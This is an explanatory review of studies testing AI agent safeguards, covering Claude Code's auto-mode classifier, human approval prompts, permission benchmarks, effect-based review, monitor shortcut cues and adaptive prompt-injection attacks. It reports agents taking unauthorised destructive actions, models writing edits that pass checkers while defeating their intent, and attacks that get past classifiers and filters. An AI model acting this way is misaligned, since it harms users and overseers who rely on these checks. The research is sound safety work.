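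Some of the damaging edits were mechanical, such as emptying a file. For the rest, the researchers showed five agent models each task's purpose but not its checker, and asked for edits that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its intent. The models wrote 38 edits, which exposed 16 defects in the checkers. In a confidentiality agreement, one edit kept the required heading but reversed the obligation beneath it. Where a checker required every item in a list to meet a standard, the easiest way to pass was to delete the item that didn't. Four of the defects were in a checker that requires a test for every part of a program. The mechanical edits couldn't test whether the checker enforced that requirement, because they change one file at a time and the requirement concerns how two files relate.

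The researchers recorded 47 defects in all, in checkers that had already passed review. After repairs, the checkers accepted none of the 171 mechanically damaged results and none of the 38 written by models. The same edits had guided the repairs, so Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't take this as proof of quality. They froze the checkers and tried a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content, leaving, for example, headings with nothing under them. The checkers accepted 14 of the 60 results damaged this way (23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14.4% to 35.4%). The earlier perfect score had shown only that the old edits no longer exposed any defects. Similarly, a test suite that kills all fourteen kinds of mutant in the workflow study could miss a kind the study didn't include.

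The researchers first counted 21 acceptances out of 67, but seven of the edits had not broken the requirement. For example, one requirement was that a program's tests contain no built-in delays, so emptying the tests did not break it. The researchers settled these cases by comparing the edits with each task's stated requirement. Using the checker's own results instead would be a mistake. They prove that if a tester discards as equivalent every mutant the checker accepts, the measured false-negative rate is zero no matter how bad the checker is. AgentAssay has a milder form of this weakness, since it presumes a mutant is equivalent when repeated runs reveal no difference.

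The same researchers also examined the 2,811 tests for their own software and found 14 that could pass with nothing to check. Some were security tests, including one to confirm that no tool accepted a file path. When the researchers disabled the step that registers tools, so the software had none, that test and two other security tests still passed. One of the 14 was hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same mistake in the checkers.

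## Human approval and automated review tested on dangerous commands

Testers can plant damaged work to measure how often an automated checker accepts something it should reject. They can test human reviewers the same way, by planting a dangerous command in an approval prompt, and can give the identical command to an action classifier. Anthropic published a large comparison of this kind in August 2026, a week before it made a classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code.

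### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness requires the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto mode replaces most of these approval prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan. From August 14, it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

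Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order of the checks. The harness stops at the first step that applies:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder run without review. The main exception is a small set of protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration.
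3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands.

Even a narrow allow rule can let a harmful command through, because the rule may match the start of the command without excluding a dangerous option later in it. Anthropic warns about this and offers a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands, though using it adds some delay.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

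The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's file of standing instructions, so a written rule such as "never delete remote branches" influences both the agent and the classifier. The harness withholds the results of tool calls, which prevents hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't use those results to determine who owns a branch.

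Some of the classifier's rules are absolute. For example, it blocks the agent from sending private data to an outside party even if the user asks for it. Other rules allow an action if the user specifically requests it. The agent may overwrite a repository's history if the user asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to clean up the repository. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". The harness may lose such a limit when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

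After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. In most sessions it receives a fixed phrase with no explanation. After repeated blocks, the harness prompts the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. At launch, Anthropic's harness ended unattended runs at that point, so the limit on repeated blocks did more to stop an agent that kept trying other routes.

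### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

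The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
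| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With no review, all 1,053 commands would have run. With human approval alone, 910 would have run (86.4%), compared with 116 (11.0%) with the classifier alone and 110 (10.4%) with both. Adding human approval to the classifier stopped six more commands, while adding the classifier to human approval stopped 800 more. In this test, the approval prompt was weakly load-bearing on its own and almost redundant once the classifier was in place.

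The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught six of the classifier's 116 misses. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p ≈ 0.005) if every command were a separate case. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few hard ones shown to many testers could account for the pattern.

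Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached the most prompts, the late group would have included more people who were careless from the start.

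The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than developers whose own work is in the repository. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier and published the result to support a change to its product. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for the testers or the classifier in this study.

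These weaknesses probably can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the study measured typical clicking rather than careful review. A person would have to catch more than 89% of such commands to outperform the classifier. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examines every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

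A safeguard can leave people worse off by making them complacent. If auto mode's users stopped watching altogether, 11% of these commands would get through, compared with 86% under the testers' review. Only a user who had been catching more than 89% beforehand would be worse off.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. It is tempting to conclude that nobody reads them, but the approval rate alone can't support that. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that a user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. The overall refusal rate is

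*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*.

Suppose 3% of prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses all of them and nothing else, so the approval rate is 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. If fewer than 3% of prompts are dangerous, which seems likely for routine coding, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. The planted commands were informative because they measured the catch rate *c* directly.

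Anthropic contrasts users' 3% refusal rate for commands with their 39% rejection rate for proposed plans. This shows that users don't approve every dialog automatically. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so a user equally attentive to both would still reject plans more often than commands.

The settings people choose are better evidence that approval prompts often protect very little, because many users let commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programming-language interpreters, which allow nearly as much. (It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.) 62%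 of users had either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The people in those sessions could gain the most from auto mode's classifier, because they otherwise have almost no review. But the new default doesn't automatically apply to users who start Claude Code with checks off or have saved that choice in their personal settings, although Anthropic may ask them once whether to switch.

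### Why one study found 17% misses and another 81%

Anthropic's March figure of 17% comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

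Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests where permission is hard to judge. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is always clear, but the exact target, its scope or the risk often isn't. A fixed list defines which items the agent may touch, and these sit alongside similar items it must leave alone.

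The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second Claude model labeled each action by comparing it with the list. A person checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
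| The 93 that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The 95% interval for the 81.0% figure is 73.8% to 87.4%, which accounts for several actions coming from the same request. The classifier made poor judgements on the actions it received. The safeguard also failed to provide complete mediation, because 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier.

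The benchmark's design probably exaggerates how often agents take that route. Its simulated cluster and storage kept their records in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the records, which in the simulation deleted the stored items. Editing a local file doesn't normally delete anything from real cloud storage, though some teams keep project files that control live systems. Edits to the simulated records account for 49 of the 78 misses in the storage tasks. Without the storage tasks, the overall miss rate would be 37 in 58, or 64%.

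The branch tasks don't have this problem, because every action in them was a shell command that went to the classifier. The classifier still allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions. Anthropic had used a vague request to clean up branches as an example of what auto mode would block, so a vendor's example is a poor substitute for a measured rate.

The classifier seemed better at catching sweeping actions than precise ones. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. Ji and colleagues say that the confidence intervals for these rates don't overlap, but the intervals they report do (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%). They also acknowledge that part of the trend comes from the mix of tasks. On systems where mistakes would do more harm, the classifier blocked more actions, both authorised and unauthorised. Needless blocks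 rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%.

Both studies can be right, because a miss rate depends on which dangerous actions the testers collected. Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, so they favour ones that people could recognise as wrong. AmPermBench puts a forbidden target next to a permitted one with a similar name. Sometimes only the output of an earlier command shows which target is forbidden, and the classifier never receives that output. The 17% also describes the classifier alone, so the closest comparison is with 70.3%, not 81.0%. Ji and colleagues warn that neither of their rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's.

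Ordinary use presumably contains some of each kind of action. If a share *q* of dangerous actions resembles those in AmPermBench and the rest resemble Anthropic's, the classifier's miss rate is

0.17(1 − *q*) + 0.70*q*.

If *q* were a quarter, it would miss about 30%. Neither study estimates *q*, so a team that often gives its agent vague instructions on shared systems should expect a miss rate well above 17%, but can't calculate it from these results.

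Ji and colleagues also ran the 128 requests on the same model with permission checks turned off. The agent completed 38 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that auto mode was decorative, because the measure counts only finished tasks. If auto mode saved somebody else's branch but the cleanup was left undone, the task would not count as a safe completion.

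The results date from April 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since moved it to Claude Sonnet 5 and added rules, including one against deleting a resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Those rules address the situations in AmPermBench, but only new measurements could show how well the classifier applies them. Ordinary edits inside the project folder still skip review.

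### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by re-examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that had a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

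These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they depend on what the software flagged. In an invented example, 24 in every 100,000 sessions end in serious harm under either mode, and the software flags all of them. It also flags many harmless auto mode sessions, perhaps because they contain blocked attempts, so that per 100,000 sessions it flags 1,000 in auto mode and only 381 in manual mode. The shares would then be 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

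Users also chose their own mode during those months. People who adopted auto mode early may have been more experienced or may have used it only for safer work. The bias could also go the other way, because auto mode suits long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor how often its software flagged each mode. The gap appeared at every severity level and is consistent with the tester study, but on its own it can't show that auto mode caused it.

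Reports from customers have a similar weakness. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes an analysis by the payroll and software company Gusto that found a denial in roughly 10% of sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials prevented harm.

The same piece suggests how some experienced users divide the work between auto mode and themselves. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session can change production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. This reserves their attention for a few consequential decisions, which is sensible if fatigue caused the decline over long sessions in the tester study.

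### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to avoid constant prompts is to have people set their own rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

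One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model referred to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked | Prompts per person |
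|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| The user, when a model refers the action | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked excess actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who were asked to approve each action individually (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

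Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision for them to make later. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two excess actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they couldn't know this in advance, but it left them with the same approval prompts as before.

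It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more of what they saw. They received prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so the prompts weren't a random selection. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, though the results were similar without them. An approval wasn't always a mistake, either. All 31 rule-writers who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, and many people would welcome such a call even if they hadn't requested it.

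Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, even though the rules blocked less. This is the gap between feeling and reality that Schneier describes.

A reviewer's effect also depends on what happens after it raises a concern. In the group with the model, the model referred all seven excess actions to the user, but people then approved nearly half of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a block stops the action unless the user steps in, so a correct judgement by the classifier has more effect.

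In Yan's study, participants who judged every action refused about 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts were for something excessive. Any of these differences could have made people more alert, so Anthropic's low figure may reflect the usual form of approval prompts as much as a general human failing. Yan's participants also had nothing real to lose.

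### Reviewing what a command did

A person reading a prompt and a classifier reading a transcript must both predict a command's effects from limited information. The same build command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script the reviewer may not have read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs the command first and reviews it afterwards.

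Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there with the network off, and withholds the output. Software records what the command did and condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. A model compares these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changed workspace and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

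One of the two benchmarks has 682 coding tasks that could each lead to harm. Wu and colleagues built the other from an existing set. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites something it shouldn't. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two versions apart, so it will tend to block both or allow both.

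| Reviewer | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and reviewing model. Between them, basing the decision on observed effects cut harm from hidden behaviour by 56 percentage points. The first row comes from the researchers' harness, so the gap between it and auto mode may be partly due to Claude Code's other software. Auto mode also ran with an OpenAI reviewing model instead of its usual Anthropic one, so 62.7% isn't the miss rate of the product as sold.

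Wu and colleagues then removed only the report of effects from Caper. On the hidden-harm tasks, harm rose from 7.8% to 17.6%, and the share of safe twins blocked rose from 1.0% to 61.8%. Without the report, the reviewer kept harm fairly low by refusing many commands. When the report gave a model's predictions instead of observed effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The report was therefore load-bearing mostly because it let the reviewer approve harmless commands. If the test had included only dangerous commands, predicted effects would have looked better than observed ones.

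Caper also reduced the share of the 682 tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% with no reviewer to 48.6%. Wu and colleagues stress that safe outcomes held steady at about 67%, but that total includes tasks on which the agent declined or stopped to ask the user, and those rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Each task ran only once, and the second benchmark tests only the kind of hidden file damage that Caper can observe. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that does nothing harmful during the trial run.

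Caper can restore only what is inside the isolated workspace. If an agent tried to delete a colleague's remote branch, the trial run would show an attempted connection that failed because the network was off. The reviewer would then have to judge the deletion from the command's wording, as auto mode's classifier does. If the network were on, the branch would be deleted before the reviewer decided.

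## Benchmark scores and adversarial tests

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode by running an agent through hundreds of tasks. It takes less compute to collect tool calls from past sessions, label each one safe or unsafe, and count how often an action classifier's outputs match the labels. No agent has to run, so researchers can score many classifiers on the same set. But the score also depends on how they assembled the set, and a classifier can score well without detecting danger.

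### Scores that a crude rule can match

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined three public datasets and asked three questions:

- Can a crude cue, such as the length of a command, predict the labels?
- Do a classifier's decisions follow the cue?
- Does changing only the cue change the decision?

One dataset comes from LinuxArena, a test environment in which agents work on live software systems and some of them carry out attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ranked 576 distinct runs, 176 of them attacks, by the average length of their shell commands. Attacks tended to have shorter commands, and ranking by length alone gave an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.910. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

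A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when its false-positive rate is kept low. In a smaller sample, a command-length threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs caught only 23% of attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, caught 43% at the same false-positive rate. The monitor still separated attacks from honest work among runs with similar command lengths (AUC .896), so it was not relying on length alone.

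Another of the datasets consists of 1,220 steps from AgentDojo. For these, a rule memorised whether most calls to each tool were unsafe and ignored everything else about the call. Its score was an F1, which combines missed dangers and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × dangers caught / (2 × dangers caught + false alarms + dangers missed).

The tool-name rule had an F1 of .901 on new tasks from its training domains, such as banking or travel. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out one whole domain at a time, its F1 fell to .495, as it caught 137 unsafe steps, missed 215 and raised 64 false alarms. Only 17% of steps in the held-out domains used a tool name that appeared in the training domains. The rule labelled all the other steps safe, so it missed every unsafe one among them.

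F1 can also be high simply because most steps in a dataset are unsafe. In the remaining dataset, from the AgentHarm benchmark, 525 of 731 steps are unsafe, so a rule that blocks everything scores .836. TS-Guard, a classifier built to judge tool calls, scored .902, only .066 higher. Harmful interactions in this dataset average about seven steps and harmless ones fewer than two. When every interaction counted equally, regardless of length, TS-Guard's score fell to .719.

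### Changing only the cue

A cue that predicts the labels may have no influence on the classifier. AgentDojo wraps planted text in tags containing the word "information". Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps that had these tags in their history and 0.4% of those that didn't. The tags may explain this gap, but so may other differences between the two groups of steps, including what the user asked for and what the agent had already done.

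Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore took 64 steps, half of them safe, and made altered copies of them. Some copies changed only the wording of the tags, some replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code, and placebo copies changed only the spacing. Haiku judged every version three times, in a mixed order.

| Edit | Change in Haiku's blocking rate | Change in GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
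| Tags reworded | −8.33 points | 0.00 points |
| Tool names replaced by codes | +11.46 points | +1.04 points |

The placebo changed Haiku's rate by only 1.6 points. A compressed version of TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the tags changed. Luna had also blocked safe steps with the tags about ten points more often than safe steps without them, but rewording the tags had no overall effect on it. An association between a cue and a classifier's decisions can therefore be misleading.

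Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits affected only its false alarms. Its accuracy was 73% on the originals, 82% with the new tags and 62% with the coded tool names. A company could report any of these figures for the same classifier and the same underlying actions.

Haiku's response to the tags may have been reasonable, because the new wording stated more plainly that the text came from an untrusted outside source, and nobody independently checked that the edits preserved the meaning. Tags that identify outside text carry information about risk. Demirkiran and Ernstberger claim that such features let a classifier take a shortcut and that evaluators should check for this, but they don't conclude that the benchmarks are broken.

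A useful companion test changes something that should affect the decision. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with identical actions and instructions. In one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which made the action unauthorised. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 15 and rated both versions the same in the other 108. The smaller model's ratings mostly didn't depend on where the instruction came from, which a benchmark of isolated actions can't reveal.

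### A good score on a different danger

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's production classifier for harmful content, on two sets of agent actions. On Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions, with 10% false alarms. The AgentDojo set had only 35 injected instructions, so the 95% interval for the 54% is about 38% to 70%.

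Ray attributes the misses to categories of harmful content that cover only some of the ways an agent can break a policy. An email to a stranger can leak a company's plans without containing anything offensive. The test may also account for some of the misses, because Llama Guard received each instruction without the surrounding conversation. A request to send an email can be innocent or malicious depending on who made it, and no classifier could tell which from the request alone.

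Even a good score on the right kind of danger doesn't show how much harm a classifier will prevent. On AgentDojo's banking instructions, the model Gemma 2 had an AUC of .92 and the small Qwen model had .73. Ray then used each model to screen the calls of a working agent. The Qwen model cut successful attacks in the banking tasks from 12 in 144 runs to none, while Gemma, at the strictest of three settings, allowed nine. The weaker scorer did better because it blocked 91% of the agent's calls, compared with Gemma's 35%. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks actions, but the number of attacks it stops also depends on where somebody sets the threshold. (The banking AUCs come from only nine injected instructions, so they are rough.)

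### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses the same text against every safeguard. An adaptive attacker observes how the protected agent responds and revises the attack. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat and compare, but a real attacker can change the wording after a failure, and even one change can matter. When Ray added one short passage, chosen in advance, to the text that 11 models were judging, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

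Schulhoff's adaptive tests were part of a larger study of 12 published defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attackers' access ranged from the model's internal workings to its outputs alone. The researchers assumed that attackers had ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take.

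The results for one model, GPT-5 Mini, show why the kind of attack matters. The adaptive attack in this table was an automated search that could query the protected agent up to 800 times.

| Safeguard | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 0% | 47% | 76% |
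| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a classifier | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 0% | 75% | 77% |

The model has a perfect score against the fixed attack with any of the safeguards or with none, so the score doesn't show whether a safeguard works. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with AgentDojo's standard attack. The adaptive attack raised *H*₀ from zero to 75%, so there were successful attacks for a safeguard to prevent. Spotlighting and PIGuard were load-bearing against this attack, though PIGuard also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about a quarter. PromptGuard did not change the attack success rate.

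Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based safeguards gave no robustness beyond that of the undefended model. That fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a safeguard and 99% with spotlighting, but not the 28-point drop for GPT-5 Mini. A longer search might eliminate that drop. A safeguard can also delay an attacker without stopping the attack. With GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search took 58 queries without a safeguard and 82 with PIGuard.

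### The attacker's knowledge and effort

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and how hard it tried. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten safeguards against a much weaker adaptive attacker. This attacker didn't know which safeguard was in use, learned only how often each attempt succeeded, and had six rounds to improve an attack. The table compares published results for PIGuard.

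| Attacker | Model behind PIGuard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | GPT-4o mini | 0% |
| Adaptive, six rounds, sees only successes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% |
| Adaptive, six rounds, sees only successes | GPT-4o mini | 28.0% |
| Adaptive, up to 800 queries, sees the filter's own scores | GPT-5 Mini | 49% |
| Adaptive, up to 800 queries, sees the filter's own scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |

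Each of these measurements can be correct. The models and test cases also differ, so the attacker's resources don't explain all of the variation. With GPT-4o mini, the same six-round attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time without a safeguard, so PIGuard prevented nearly half of those attacks, compared with its perfect score against the fixed attacker.

Other safeguards show the same pattern. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each safeguard with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

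Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues found that attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini in 17.3% of cases when the user had fully specified the action, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A filter can look for text that reads like an instruction, but in the second case the user has asked the agent to follow instructions it finds. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would therefore understate the risk for users who make open-ended ones.

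Safeguards that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks better than those that try to recognise hostile text. Progent, which limits tool calls by rule, let through at most 11% of attacks in any category of request. CaMeL was the most effective safeguard overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their study. These systems fix the plan before the agent reads any outside text, so attacks on most of the chosen scenarios were bound to fail.

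Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent separately with a small Qwen model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, designed with the safeguard in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attacks, so it was probably not a hard test. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small data point from a weak model and a single handwritten attack. They say it is consistent with rule-based enforcement being harder to defeat but doesn't establish it.

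### The number of tries

Narisetty and colleagues also quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding environments. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after *k* attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*,

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts at those kept failing. A single-attempt rate therefore badly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, but compounding it as if attempts were independent overstates the danger.

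A safeguard's effect can also depend on how many times an attacker tries. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards were still load-bearing. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

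For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The rate may have risen from zero because the attacks or environments were harder, and not because the newer model was weaker. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These improvements lower the risk to users but also leave outside safeguards with fewer successful attacks to prevent, as in the Trajectory Labs test.

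### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many people with different ideas. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants and compared it with their automated search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search ran on only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

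Two other competitions mainly tested models, so they are better evidence of how often agents give in than of what outside safeguards contribute.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the 2025 competition. It gives a success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, where the hostile text arrives through outside material, and 5.7% for direct attacks, where the attacker writes to the agent. The overall rate is given as 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%, so the published rates must be something other than the share of all attempts that succeeded.

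A similar ambiguity affects the 2026 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final reply. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate of any model, at 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results.

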